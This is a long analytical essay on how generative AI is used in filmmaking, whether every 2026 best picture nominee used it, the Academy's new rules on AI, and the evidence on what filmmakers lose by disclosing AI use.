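The strongest evidence in the AI companies' favour is Jon Erwin's *Young Washington*, which opened around the start of July 2026. The system that Erwin's company developed with Luma needs no green screen and, according to eNCA, no motion-capture suits. With a green screen, a computer can separate the actors from the background by removing one colour. Without one, the software presumably has to work out each actor's outline from the picture. The system's speed matters most, because the director sees the generated surroundings while there is still time for another take.

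Suppose an actor wading across a river looks to the left, and the generated rapids come from the right. With conventional effects, the director might discover the mismatch months later, when bringing the actor back would be expensive. With this process, the director can spot it while the actor is still on set in costume. The camera also records the faces and performances, so the model doesn't have to keep a character looking the same from shot to shot, which is one of the things generators do worst.

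Piwoński (2026) reports in *AI coraz śmielej wkracza do Hollywood* that the filmmakers disclosed using generative AI in more than 100 shots. If the film has 1,500 shots, a plausible number for a feature, 100 would be about 7% of them. But eNCA calls it the first feature "built on this approach", which could easily suggest that the actors spend the whole film in a generated world. Erwin's joint venture with Luma began only in April, and the film opened in July, so the crew must have shot most of it before the venture began. The quick previews may therefore reflect the partners' current system better than what happened on that set.

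The film's budget was about $20 million, half its reported takings by late July. D'Silva (2026), in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*, reports Erwin's view that AI kept the production safe and affordable. The safety claim is easy to believe for the torrent that AI added to a trench, since no actor had to stand in rushing water. The claim about affordability is plausible, but nobody has published what the same film would have cost without AI, and that figure can't be inferred from ticket sales.

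Using AI doesn't guarantee a small budget. *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* (Zemler, 2026) describes a film about the inventor of bitcoin that cost more than three times as much as Erwin's. According to massiveflux, Liman calls it "the first fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film". Yet Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson acted in it, inside a large grey box, so it isn't fully generated in any ordinary sense. This is the clearest overstatement of any case here, but it came from a director, and Min's sentence is about AI companies.

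### Runway's "invisible" technology

eNCA quotes Runway as saying in May 2026 that in many cases, given a strong enough story, its technology was "now good enough to become invisible". The qualifications make the claim almost impossible to refute, because if viewers notice the AI, Runway can answer that the story was weak or that this wasn't one of the many cases. "Invisible" could also mean either that viewers can't tell generated footage from filmed footage, or only that they are too absorbed to care, which has always been true of cheap effects in good films.

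Examples from cinemas don't help much because the public record consists mostly of failures. People at early screenings of *Ice Cream Man* spotted generated material, but nobody complains about generated material they don't notice. A fair test would show 400 people one finished shot each from real productions, with half the shots generated, and ask whether theirs was generated. Guessing would give about 50% correct, with a margin of about five points. A result of 52% would support Runway's claim in its strong sense, and 70% would contradict it. The result would apply only to the models and shots tested, and the models change every few months.

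Later comments by Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, make Runway's claim look premature. When he announced an AI-focused studio in the autumn, he said that AI output had been "slop" until very recently and that something had changed in the last couple of months, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* (1 October). That would date the improvement to roughly August, three months after Runway said the technology was good enough to go unnoticed. Neither is a neutral judge, since both gain if people believe in AI films. They may also have had different standards, since Runway was talking about many cases and Katzenberg about making features and television series.

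### Whole films

ByteDance advertises clips of 30 seconds or more from Seedance 2.5, with up to 180 seconds in a trial version, so complaints based on the 15-second limit of Robinson's clip are out of date. A 90-minute film would still need 180 clips of 30 seconds, even if every one worked the first time. TechRadar reports that an AI-generated trailer, *The Gifted*, recently won a competition that puts $2.5 million towards turning it into a full-length film, so the winner is also still a sample rather than a feature.

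Some companies have disclosed more about how they made their films. In August, *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026) reported that Higgsfield, an AI video company, had made the feature-length *Hell Grind* and then released its prompts through a free online course. The course is also advertising, but publishing the prompts is unusually open and gives outsiders something to check, which Robinson's post did not. To judge how much work the film took, they would also need to know how many clips the company threw away.

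*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a dark science fiction film by Zack London, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) calls it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature and says that generative AI created every image. "Fully" applies only to the pictures. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, reports that London worked with 31 people, including a co-writer, voice actors, composers, editors and animators. London's own claim was much more modest than "fully AI". He described the technique as "a new form of CGI" that made otherwise unaffordable scenes possible.

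A small team can now make a feature without filming anything, a claim that would have sounded like vendors' hype not long ago. But the film took a crew of 31, which doesn't support Reese's prediction of one person matching Hollywood alone. The first audience reviews were mixed. One viewer found the film boring and badly written, and another called it "deeply resonant", but Camp warns that there is no way to know whether any of the reviewers had seen it. Critics had not yet published reviews, and the film doesn't open widely until 22 January.

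## Whether every best picture nominee used AI

Min said that every best picture nominee of 2026 had used AI in its production, and contrasted the quiet around them with the row over *The Brutalist* a year earlier, which began when a member of the film's crew talked frankly about his work. Her statement about the nominees is the easiest part of her claim to test, because it concerns ten known films and one exception would refute it.

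### What the editor of *The Brutalist* disclosed

Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist* follows a fictional Hungarian architect who moves to the United States after the Holocaust. In January 2025 its editor, Dávid Jancsó, explained in RedShark News' *Why Oscar contender The Brutalist was shot on VistaVision* how his team had corrected the Hungarian spoken by its stars, Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. Both had worked with a coach, but Jancsó, a native speaker, wanted dialogue that Hungarians couldn't fault. The crew first had the actors re-record the hardest sounds, then tried other actors' voices, without success.

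The team turned to Respeecher, a Ukrainian voice-conversion company, and fed its software recordings of both stars and of Jancsó. "Most of their Hungarian dialogue has a part of me talking in there," he said, although he described the changes as mainly "replacing letters here and there". He added that an editor could do this by hand in ordinary sound software, but the film had so much Hungarian dialogue that they needed a faster method.

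TheWrap's *‘The Brutalist’ Editor Admits Film Used AI* reported that the altered speech was only about two minutes long, a reading of a letter from Brody's character to his wife. It "understood" that Respeecher had touched nothing else in the actor's performance. That is hard to reconcile with Jancsó's account, which covered "most of their Hungarian dialogue" and described a job too big to do by hand. TheWrap named no source for its version, whereas Jancsó supplied part of the voice, so his account is the better evidence.

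RedShark News also reported that generative AI had produced architectural drawings and finished buildings for the closing sequence at the Venice Biennale. PC Gamer's *Film director clarifies that historical epic The Brutalist did use AI* cited an earlier interview in which the production designer, Judy Becker, described a different process, with an architecture consultant using the image generator Midjourney to produce Brutalist-style structures for an illustrator to redraw. People in Lila Shapiro's investigation used redrawing to hide their use of AI, but Becker had discussed it openly before anyone complained.

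Corbet responded in a statement to Deadline that the performances were "completely their own", that Respeecher had refined certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian, and that no English dialogue had changed. He thus confirmed the editor's disclosure but played down its importance. Corbet also denied that Becker's team had used AI to create or render the buildings, and said artists had drawn the images by hand. His denial and Becker's account can both be true if he meant the finished pictures rather than the ideas behind them.

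The film had ten nominations, according to Nover (2025). It won three Oscars, for Brody's performance, the cinematography and the score, and lost best picture to *Anora*. PetaPixel suggests that it may have lost because of the backlash, but this is conjecture. Brody won for the performance that the software had altered, as Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry* (2025) pointed out, and the same Academy members vote on both awards. They rank the best picture nominees, though, so a film that a minority strongly dislikes may do worse there than in the acting race. The Academy doesn't publish vote counts, and the film's 215-minute length may also have hurt its chances.

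Binns and Thomas name three 2025 best picture nominees with known AI use in addition to *The Brutalist*: *Dune: Part Two*, *A Complete Unknown* and *Emilia Pérez*, which used a cloned voice. So AI use was already publicly known for four of that year's ten nominees. Min claimed that all ten nominees in 2026 had used it.

### What films had to report in 2026

Seven weeks after the 2025 ceremony, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced a rule on generative AI in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). Under this rule, AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship", but the Academy gave them no information for judging this.

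The full rulebook from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) lists what producers had to submit for a film to be eligible: complete screen credits, the name of a cinema that had shown the film, the dates and times of the screenings, and a form signed by every credited producer. The list includes no statement about AI. Credits can give a clue, as they did for *Ice Cream Man*, but they name companies and people, not software. Contenders for the visual effects award also show voters short reels of their work, but a reel can show a shot before and after the artists worked on it without revealing which software they used.

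Another change in the same announcement may explain some of the "crickets" Min noticed. The Academy told its members, film companies and anyone directly associated with an eligible film not to publicly disparage "the techniques used in" any film, and threatened penalties. A campaign that suspected a competitor of using AI-generated backgrounds would have risked a penalty by posting about it.

### *Sinners*

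The best evidence for Min's claim comes from *Sinners*, Ryan Coogler's vampire film, which had 16 nominations. Michael B. Jordan plays twin brothers who appear on screen together and eventually fight each other. The Ankler's *The Oscars' AI Lie*, a column written after the nominations, reported that the film used REVIZE, a toolset from the Australian effects company Rising Sun Pictures. The company's own *RSP's REVIZE* describes it as a "toolkit for Machine Learning" and lists uses including face replacement, de-ageing and body replacement.

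befores & afters' *The art of twinning* (2025) explains how the crew used it. For the fight, Jordan played one brother against a stunt double, and then the two swapped roles. Rising Sun had to put Jordan's head on the double's body without losing Jordan's acting. So after a take, Jordan put on the Halo rig, a light ring of cameras that rested on his shoulders, and went through the moment again in the same place and light. Artists matched a digital model to the double's movements. The machine-learning tool then turned the model's face into Jordan's, using the expressions that the Halo cameras had recorded. It could also create views of him from angles that no camera had covered. The company processed around 125,000 images of faces, and its reference material came to more than 52 terabytes.

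Jordan, who has also directed himself, spotted a flaw in an early test: "Those are not my ears, that's not my hairline." Some shots therefore needed a whole new head. The crew didn't need a machine-learned face for others, such as the shot in the brothers' first scene where they pass a cigarette back and forth for 1,350 frames, nearly a minute. They filmed Jordan twice with a crane that could repeat its movements exactly, and four artists joined the takes with conventional compositing.

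Whether the fight counts as generative AI depends on how one reads the definition. The tool produced new pictures of Jordan from patterns in training data, which fits the plain wording. Binns and Thomas's narrower use of the term would probably exclude it, and the film's effects supervisor, Michael Ralla, seems to draw a similar line. He told Sweeney, in *Stake Land*, that Coogler had refused to look at AI-generated concept art, with its extra fingers and eyes, and wanted to "hire a real human" to draw it. Ralla's team also tested deepfakes, but rejected them because the quality wasn't good enough and they tend to keep the stunt double's performance under the actor's face. A listener who thinks of generative AI as typing a prompt would say that *Sinners* avoided it, but under the plain wording the film used it for the replaced heads in its climax.

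The makers of *Sinners*, the year's most nominated film, used AI, as Min claimed, but they did not hide it. They described their AI tool in detail in the effects press. More than three months before the nominations, *Mixing the Real and Unreal to Illuminate the Underworld of Sinners* (Hogg, 2025) quoted Rising Sun's supervisor praising "cutting edge" machine learning. Voters who saw only the advertisements might not have known.

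### *F1*, *One Battle After Another* and *Frankenstein*

*F1*, the racing drama with Brad Pitt, probably used machine learning, but the evidence is circumstantial. Animation Magazine lists five companies that shared 2,500 effects shots, including Metaphysic, the AI company that made Tom Hanks look younger in *Here* and that specialises in replacing faces. Creative Tech Orbit reports that face replacement put the actors into shots of real Formula One drivers, but neither publication says Metaphysic did those shots. Lola VFX, another of the five, could have done them without AI, since it has altered actors' faces for years with conventional compositing.

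The evidence that *One Battle After Another*, Paul Thomas Anderson's thriller, used AI is weaker. The Ankler's columnist wrote that AI-assisted tools "were likely used" for dialogue cleanup, sound balancing, stabilisation and faster editing, and called all of this standard. The columnist inferred this from what most productions do. The film's representative did not respond to a request for comment, but silence during an awards campaign is very little evidence. The column also comes from Min's own company, so it isn't independent support for her claim.

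Members of the editing team for *One Battle After Another* gave a long interview to Boris FX. They described screening each day's footage on film, cutting workprints by hand and adjusting the sound live on a mixing board, but mentioned no AI tool. A crew this committed to working on film might well avoid AI where it could. But the interviewees were picture editors, and a separate sound team would have cleaned up the dialogue.

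*Frankenstein* is the only nominee here whose maker has flatly rejected generative AI. Guillermo del Toro was talking about his own films when he said, "I am not interested, nor will I ever be interested" (TheWrap, *Guillermo del Toro Says He Would 'Rather Die' Than Use Generative AI*). In *Breaking the Ice and Bringing Creatures to Life* (Newbold and Stobie, 2026), a supervisor at Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) discusses the roughly 200 shots his company made for the film. His artists studied real wolves, copied a stuffed deer that del Toro had chosen, and animated much of the breaking ice by hand instead of simulating it. He mentions no AI, but ILM published the interview to promote its own work and was only one of the film's two main effects companies.

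Del Toro's refusal covers generative AI, so it doesn't rule out other machine-learning tools, such as one that separates a wolf from its background. A director also can't see everything that contractors do, but del Toro is known for inspecting such work closely, and no evidence contradicts him.

### The ten films

PBS published the full list of nominees. In the table, "nothing found" means interviews about the film revealed no use of AI tools, and "not checked" means the film isn't counted as evidence for or against Min's claim.

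| Nominee | AI use | Kind of tool | Source | Any denial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sinners* | Documented | Machine-learning face and head replacement; arguably generative | befores & afters, Hogg | Director refused AI-generated concept art |
| *F1* | Likely | Face replacement, method not stated; an AI company among the vendors | Animation Magazine, Creative Tech Orbit | None found |
| *One Battle After Another* | Inferred | Sound, stabilisation and editing tools | The Ankler | None found; representative did not respond |
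| *Frankenstein* | Nothing found | None identified | Newbold and Stobie | Director rejects generative AI in his films |
| *Bugonia* | Not checked | – | – | – |
| *Hamnet* | Not checked | – | – | – |
| *Marty Supreme* | Not checked | – | – | – |
| *The Secret Agent* | Not checked | – | – | – |
| *Sentimental Value* | Not checked | – | – | – |
| *Train Dreams* | Not checked | – | – | – |

If AI means any machine-learning tool, the available evidence shows that one of the ten nominees used it and that a second probably did. The real number is almost certainly much higher, because machine-learning tools for cleaning up sound and separating figures from backgrounds are so common. If AI means only generative AI, one nominee arguably used it and none clearly did. One director says his film used none, and if that is true of all his contractors as well, the claim that every nominee used generative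 AI is false.

"Every" is a demanding word even for the broad version. Suppose that each film had a 95% chance of passing through some machine-learning tool, and that the films were independent of each other. The chance that all ten did so would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60%, which is well short of Min's "some certainty". Raising the figure for each film to 99% gives about 90%. For generative AI, a generous 80% per film gives only 11%.

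Films aren't really independent, since they hire the same companies and use the same software. This makes all ten more likely to be alike, so the true chances are probably higher than these. The overlap is also growing. In September, befores & afters (2026) reported that Rising Sun's parent company was extending REVIZE to three sister studios. The broad version of Min's claim is therefore probably true. The narrow version is more likely false, mainly because of *Frankenstein*, though nobody has proved it either way.

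### What finding nothing is worth

A search that finds no mention of AI is stronger evidence against some uses than others, because crews like to talk about spectacular work and rarely mention routine repairs. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 films used a learned tool to clean up dialogue, and that the crew mentions it in only 5% of those cases. Then 855 films used the tool without the crew mentioning it, and 100 never used it. If a search turns up nothing about a film, the chance that it used the tool falls only from 90% to 855 / 955, or about 89.5%.

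Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 films used machine learning to replace a face, and that 60% of those crews talk about it. The other 200 crews stay silent, as do the 500 that didn't use it, so finding no reports about a film lowers the chance that it used the technique from 50% to about 29%. That is real evidence, though far from proof. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of reports about *One Battle After Another* is hardly evidence against the broad claim.

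Silence about generative AI is harder to interpret because its uses vary so much. Min spoke of the production process, which includes images that never reach the screen. Her claim would be true of *Train Dreams* if an assistant had generated one sketch of a farmhouse for the film and then thrown it away. An interview with an effects supervisor would not reveal the sketch, which the supervisor might never have heard of. Only the producers could settle the question, by asking each department and vendor and publishing the answers, which the 2026 rules did not require.

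### The rules for the next Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its rules on 1 May 2026, ten weeks after Min's interview. The changes apply to films released in 2026, which compete at the 99th Oscars in 2027. According to its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and is "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy also reserved the right to ask for more information about a film's use of generative AI and its human authorship.

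The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer from the production company Particle6. According to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026), a March Instagram post in Norwood's name read, "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" The rule is harder to apply to *As Deep as the Grave*, which Binns and Thomas describe as featuring an AI-generated likeness of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. The role can't earn an acting nomination if no human performed it, but if another actor performed it under Kilmer's face, it is unclear from the announcement whose performance it would be.

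Brody's altered Hungarian would probably still qualify, since he gave the performance and agreed to the changes. Jordan's twins probably would too. The announcement doesn't limit how much software may alter a human performance, or define "human-authored". A writer who asked a chatbot for notes and then wrote every line could therefore reasonably claim to meet the standard, while one who polished a generated draft would have a much weaker claim.

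Rottenberg's *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* described the Academy as drawing "a clearer line". That is fair for acting and writing, but everything else remains open to AI. A film with generated crowds, backgrounds or voices in minor roles can still win best picture, and voters still have to decide how much human authorship is enough.

The Next Web reported a stricter requirement, that producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" when they submit a film. The Academy's announcement doesn't mention an affidavit, so the report needs confirmation. If the affidavit exists, a producer who knowingly signed a false one would be telling the kind of lie that Min alleged.

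"Don't ask, don't tell" was half right about the 2026 awards. The Academy didn't ask about AI on its general entry form, but filmmakers were free to discuss it, and the *Sinners* crew disclosed a great deal. The phrase no longer describes the acting and writing awards, where eligibility now depends on human work. In the other categories the Academy may ask about AI, and it has some leverage because its earlier rulebook already let it declare any submission ineligible without appeal. Binns and Thomas go too far in calling the new rules as much about disclosure as about eligibility, since the announcement doesn't require films to volunteer anything about AI or commit the Academy to publishing what it learns. A studio could answer every question truthfully in private without the public learning whether its film had used AI.

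## What filmmakers risk by admitting AI use

A filmmaker who followed every rule in using AI can still be hurt by admitting it. Viewers may stay away, employers may pay less, colleagues may turn hostile, and people who admired the work may wonder who did it. *The Brutalist* won three Oscars even though its editor had spoken openly about using AI, but its director had to defend his actors' performances during the awards campaign.

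### What audiences tell pollsters

Public tolerance depends heavily on what the AI did. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 US adult citizens in October 2025 whether it was "acceptable or unacceptable for filmmakers to use artificial intelligence" in 15 ways. The margin of error was four points. The table gives the results for eight of these uses. Respondents who chose neither answer were unsure.

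| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Generating dialogue in a language the actors don't speak | 45% | 33% |
| De-ageing an actor | 38% | 40% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% |

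Most Americans would probably not have minded the larger crowds and establishing shots that Netflix described to its investors. A screenwriter risks more by admitting to using a chatbot, although some respondents may have thought "writing the script" meant that AI wrote all of it. None of the 15 uses in the survey was as modest as asking for notes on a second act.

A film can also face criticism from the 21% who object to generated effects, even with majority approval. That is enough people to fill a comment thread, and people who don't mind have little reason to post.

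People under 30 were less accepting of generated effects than those 65 and over (49% to 74%), but more accepting of de-ageing (46% to 31%). When YouGov asked how an AI-generated character in a live-action film would affect people's interest in watching, 53% of all respondents and 59% of those under 30 said it would decrease. Of all respondents, 6% said it would increase.

Studios have good reason to care what this group thinks. Advanced Television's *Gen Z reshaping the modern box office* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Ampere Analysis that found 61% of US internet users aged 18 to 24 had been to the cinema in the previous six months, compared with 52% of all users. Social media buzz influenced the younger group's choices more, so an online row could drive away some of a film's likeliest customers.

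In November 2026, TheWrap's *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) quoted Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville who noticed the generated animation in Eli Roth's *Ice Cream Man* at the cinema and found it "really off-putting". The research firm NRG collected data for the article on Gen Z, people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. According to Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, a Russian summary, nearly two-thirds of Gen Z respondents considered it unacceptable to create main characters with AI. Yet 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among millennials or Generation X.

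The summary gives neither NRG's sample size nor its question wording, so small differences from YouGov's figures aren't meaningful. The two results are compatible, because someone can reject an AI-generated hero and still be curious about a film with AI-generated scenery. They don't support the claim that young people hate AI in films more than anyone else.

Some people don't care whether media is made with AI. The data company Luminate reported in July 2026 that US consumers were on balance more wary than willing to engage with such media. But according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are 'more wary than willing' to engage with AI*, 40% were neither more nor less interested in a video game with AI-made characters, environments or dialogue, and about a third felt the same about AI in other media. Consumers objected most to news written with AI. Admitting that a film used AI won't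 deter or attract indifferent viewers.

Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. A Duke University page cites a YouGov poll in Britain in which 48% thought it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI and 39% did not. It also cites a study by the radio company iHeartMedia in which 75% said they didn't want AI in their media.

### What people pay to see

People who disapprove of AI in a poll may still buy a ticket because their friends are going. *Young Washington* took twice its budget at the box office after its makers had talked about their AI-generated shots. *How Hollywood's youngest filmmakers are exposing Gen Z's real problem with AI* (Litman, 2026) reports that *Backrooms*, whose director would like generative AI to disappear, took more than $270 million. Litman, a consultant at the advertising agency Ogilvy, treats such successes as a sign of what young people want instead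 of AI. But ticket sales don't show why people came, and the popular internet legend behind *Backrooms* would probably have drawn them whatever software its crew had used.

A proper test would show the same film to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one about the AI, but none of the experiments described here used a film or a script. The best evidence about real spending comes from Kickstarter, where people pledge money to unfinished projects, including films. In August 2023 the site began requiring creators to state publicly how they had used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared 35,832 projects of all kinds from the years before and after the rule. AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the others.

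The first figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the money pledged. The coefficient for AI-related projects after the rule was −0.507, and

e^(−0.507) − 1 ≈ −0.398

Before the rule, these projects had raised about 25% more than otherwise similar ones. Afterwards they raised about 25% less.

That is a large drop, and the two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule. But the researchers identified AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", so many of the creators had mentioned AI before the rule required it. Some were selling AI products rather than using AI to make something else. About 15% of the sample counted as AI-related, yet only 6% of the projects after the rule disclosed any use of AI. Backers may also have grown tired of AI in general that year. The study is good evidence that AI can put off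 paying customers, but 40% is a poor guide to how much a particular film would lose by admitting AI use.

Projects suffered more when AI did most of the work. Specific, personal explanations from creators reduced the damage, while very enthusiastic ones increased it. Follow-up experiments suggested that the enthusiasm made readers suspect exaggeration. A director who calls AI a thrilling new collaborator may therefore do worse than one who says it drew the rooftops in 12 shots.

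### Lower pay

Freelancers face a more immediate risk, because an employer can cut their fee. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 people. In one, 303 participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered an average of $47 when they heard nothing about AI, and $33 when the designer had asked to use it. The difference was 1.23 standard deviations, very large for an experiment of this kind.

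People still penalized AI use when real money was at stake. Kim and colleagues took four social media posts by gig workers, two of them written with AI, and labelled two at random as AI-assisted. Each of 140 "managers" then divided a $1 bonus among the four workers. The two with the AI label received 35 cents between them, and the other two received 65 cents. In a further study, 505 managers each saw only one post and could award up to $5. They gave an average of $2.28 when they believed the worker had used AI, 30% less than the $3.27 they gave when they heard nothing about AI use.

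In another of the studies, a designer who worked with a second human designer received a higher offer than one who worked alone, so getting help did not in itself lower pay. Participants paid people who used AI less because they thought those people deserved less credit. This effect was weaker when an employment contract specified the bonus, which suggests that a writer whose union guarantees a minimum fee has less to lose by admitting AI use than a freelance concept artist who negotiates every job.

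A filmmaker who admits using AI could also lose the job. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one. In the first, 497 participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those with the AI tool expected others to think them lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention using it. In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees and judged those who had AI help to be lazier and less competent than those who had human help or none.

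In the third experiment, about 1,700 people played hiring managers, whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to avoid candidates who used it daily, while frequent users tended to prefer them. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI. An effects artist might therefore benefit from mentioning AI use to a company full of AI enthusiasts, but a storyboard artist might not benefit from telling a director who draws by hand. All four experiments used online participants judging strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the effect could be weaker between people who know each other. Hollywood hires largely through personal contacts, so the penalty may be smaller for people with established reputations.

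### Colleagues and credit

Film crews depend on favours, such as an editor staying late to fix someone else's shot. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people were less willing to help a colleague who worked with AI, because they saw that colleague as dependent on it. The study was not about film, where resentment could well be stronger. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) reports that employment in film and video production in Los Angeles has fallen 30% from its peak in late 2022. An assistant whose friends have just lost their jobs may resent a colleague for using AI even if the rules allowed it.

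Filmmakers can draw criticism even when they try to use AI carefully. Snow writes that when the actor Natasha Lyonne announced a film that would use what she called ethical AI, one Reddit user said they would rather have learned that she was a Scientologist.

Credit matters more in film than in most industries because it helps people win awards and get their next job. The same work can seem worse once people believe a machine made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated paintings. Paintings labelled as AI-generated received lower marks for beauty, novelty and meaning than the same paintings labelled as human-made.

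The amount of AI use admitted also matters. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI programs that grade research papers. They showed no bias when told that AI had merely assisted a paper's authors, but all of them gave lower ratings when told that AI had done all the work. The researchers concluded that authors have an incentive to understate AI's role. Software may not judge as people do, but filmmakers have the same incentive, and it favours a small admission over silence or a full account. When Roth corrected himself, he said the AI was in "a very small portion of a few scenes". That may be accurate, but a director who had used AI in a large portion would have reason to say the same.

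Filmmakers who hide their use of AI may still believe in disclosing it. In *Filmmaker Survey Generative AI and Documentary Film* (2025), 70% of documentary makers said it was important to tell funders how a film uses AI, and 68% said the same about audiences. Fewer thought it important to explain how AI had affected the film's artistic approach, with 49% saying so for funders and 36% for audiences. These are statements of principle, and filmmakers risk nothing by making them until they have a film to sell.

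### When someone else reveals it

Experiments suggest that people often trust someone less for disclosing AI use. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 such experiments. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results: trust fell by 16% for professors who used AI in grading, 18% for firms that disclosed it in advertisements, and 20% for graphic designers. Participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and neither softer wording nor compulsory disclosure prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology.

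The designers are the closest match to film workers, and a fifth is a lot of trust to lose for admitting AI use. But Schilke and Reimann also found that being exposed by someone else did more damage than disclosing it. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, they describe the choice as risking a backlash now or exposure later.

Not every disclosure has this effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, found that the effect depended on how much detail the disclosure gave. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged those who used AI for personal tasks much more harshly than those who used it to write code or organise schedules. Breaking down a script into shooting days is close to organising a schedule, while writing a dying character's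 last speech is closer to a personal task.

### When silence is cheaper

The choice can be written as a small calculation. Let D be the cost of admitting AI use, in lost tickets and lost work. If someone else reveals it, the filmmaker still pays D, plus an extra cost L for having seemed deceitful. If q is the chance of exposure, silence is cheaper while

q × (D + L) < D

Suppose that admitting AI use would cost a production company $300,000, and that seeming deceitful would cost another $1.2 million. A company that hid its AI use and was exposed would then lose $1.5 million, so silence is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20% ($300,000 / $1.5 million). The table shows how the answer changes. All the figures are invented, and they leave out any effect an admission might have on the film's copyright.

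| Situation | Cost of admitting | Cost if exposed | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 10% | $150,000 | Silence |
| AI becomes easier to detect | $300,000 | $1.5 million | 30% | $450,000 | Admitting |
| People accept AI but still resent secrecy | $100,000 | $1.3 million | 10% | $130,000 | Admitting |
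| People accept AI and mind secrecy less | $100,000 | $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | Silence |
| Admitting attracts $250,000 of investment | $50,000 | $1.5 million | 10% | $150,000 | Admitting |

Easier detection always gives filmmakers more reason to admit using AI. Wider acceptance of AI encourages them to admit it only if people still resent secrecy after they stop resenting AI. If both resentments fade together, filmmakers have less to fear from either admitting AI use or being found out, and may not bother to mention it.

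Silence can therefore be the better bet even when exposure does more harm than disclosure. If a designer would lose 20% of clients' trust by admitting AI use and 25% by being exposed, silence would be the better bet until the chance of exposure reached 80%. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) built a more detailed model for sites such as YouTube, with a similar discount for labelled AI work and a further loss of trust for creators whom the site catches. They also included a penalty that the site can impose, which would directly increase the harm from exposure.

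The calculation also helps explain which uses people hide. The public is fairly accepting of a generated skyline, and a vendor holds working files that could reveal it, so admitting it costs little and hiding it carries some risk. A chatbot's help with a script is much less acceptable and leaves almost no evidence outside the writer's own account. If the chance of exposure were 1%, the expected cost of silence in the first row would fall to $15,000, a twentieth of the cost of admitting. Public admissions will therefore probably overrepresent effects shots relative to screenplays, although some people tell the truth even when it costs them money. This pattern fits Min's charge against writers better than her charge against studios.

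Detection may not improve as quickly as viewers think. In the YouGov survey, 61% of those under 30 believed that they could spot an AI-generated character, but that doesn't show that they can. University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use* describes research finding that people seldom suspect AI in everyday messages. Horror fans who read the credits are more alert. A filmmaker may also care about the timing of exposure, since it does less harm after the opening weekend or the Oscar vote.

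Some evidence suggests that the penalty for admitting AI use can disappear where its use is accepted. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to assess identical code. The engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (November 2026) reported no such penalty among code reviewers who were used to AI. The later study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the earlier one. But only 28 of 238 written comments on the AI-labelled code mentioned AI, so some reviewers may have overlooked the label.

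Hollywood professionals, at least, may be moving the same way. Snow reports that Sandra Bullock told an industry summit to "lean into" AI, and that her advice sounded more like common sense than betrayal. If producers accept AI before audiences do, crews will tell each other they use it long before anyone tells the public.

### Publicity for using AI, and for refusing it

Some companies gain more than they lose by announcing that they use AI. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* says that studios founded to make films with AI, along with independents, have adopted it most aggressively and "in the open". These companies need to impress investors, and they have few existing fans who might be offended. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a small science fiction film, got national news coverage that it would have been unlikely to get without the words "fully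 AI".

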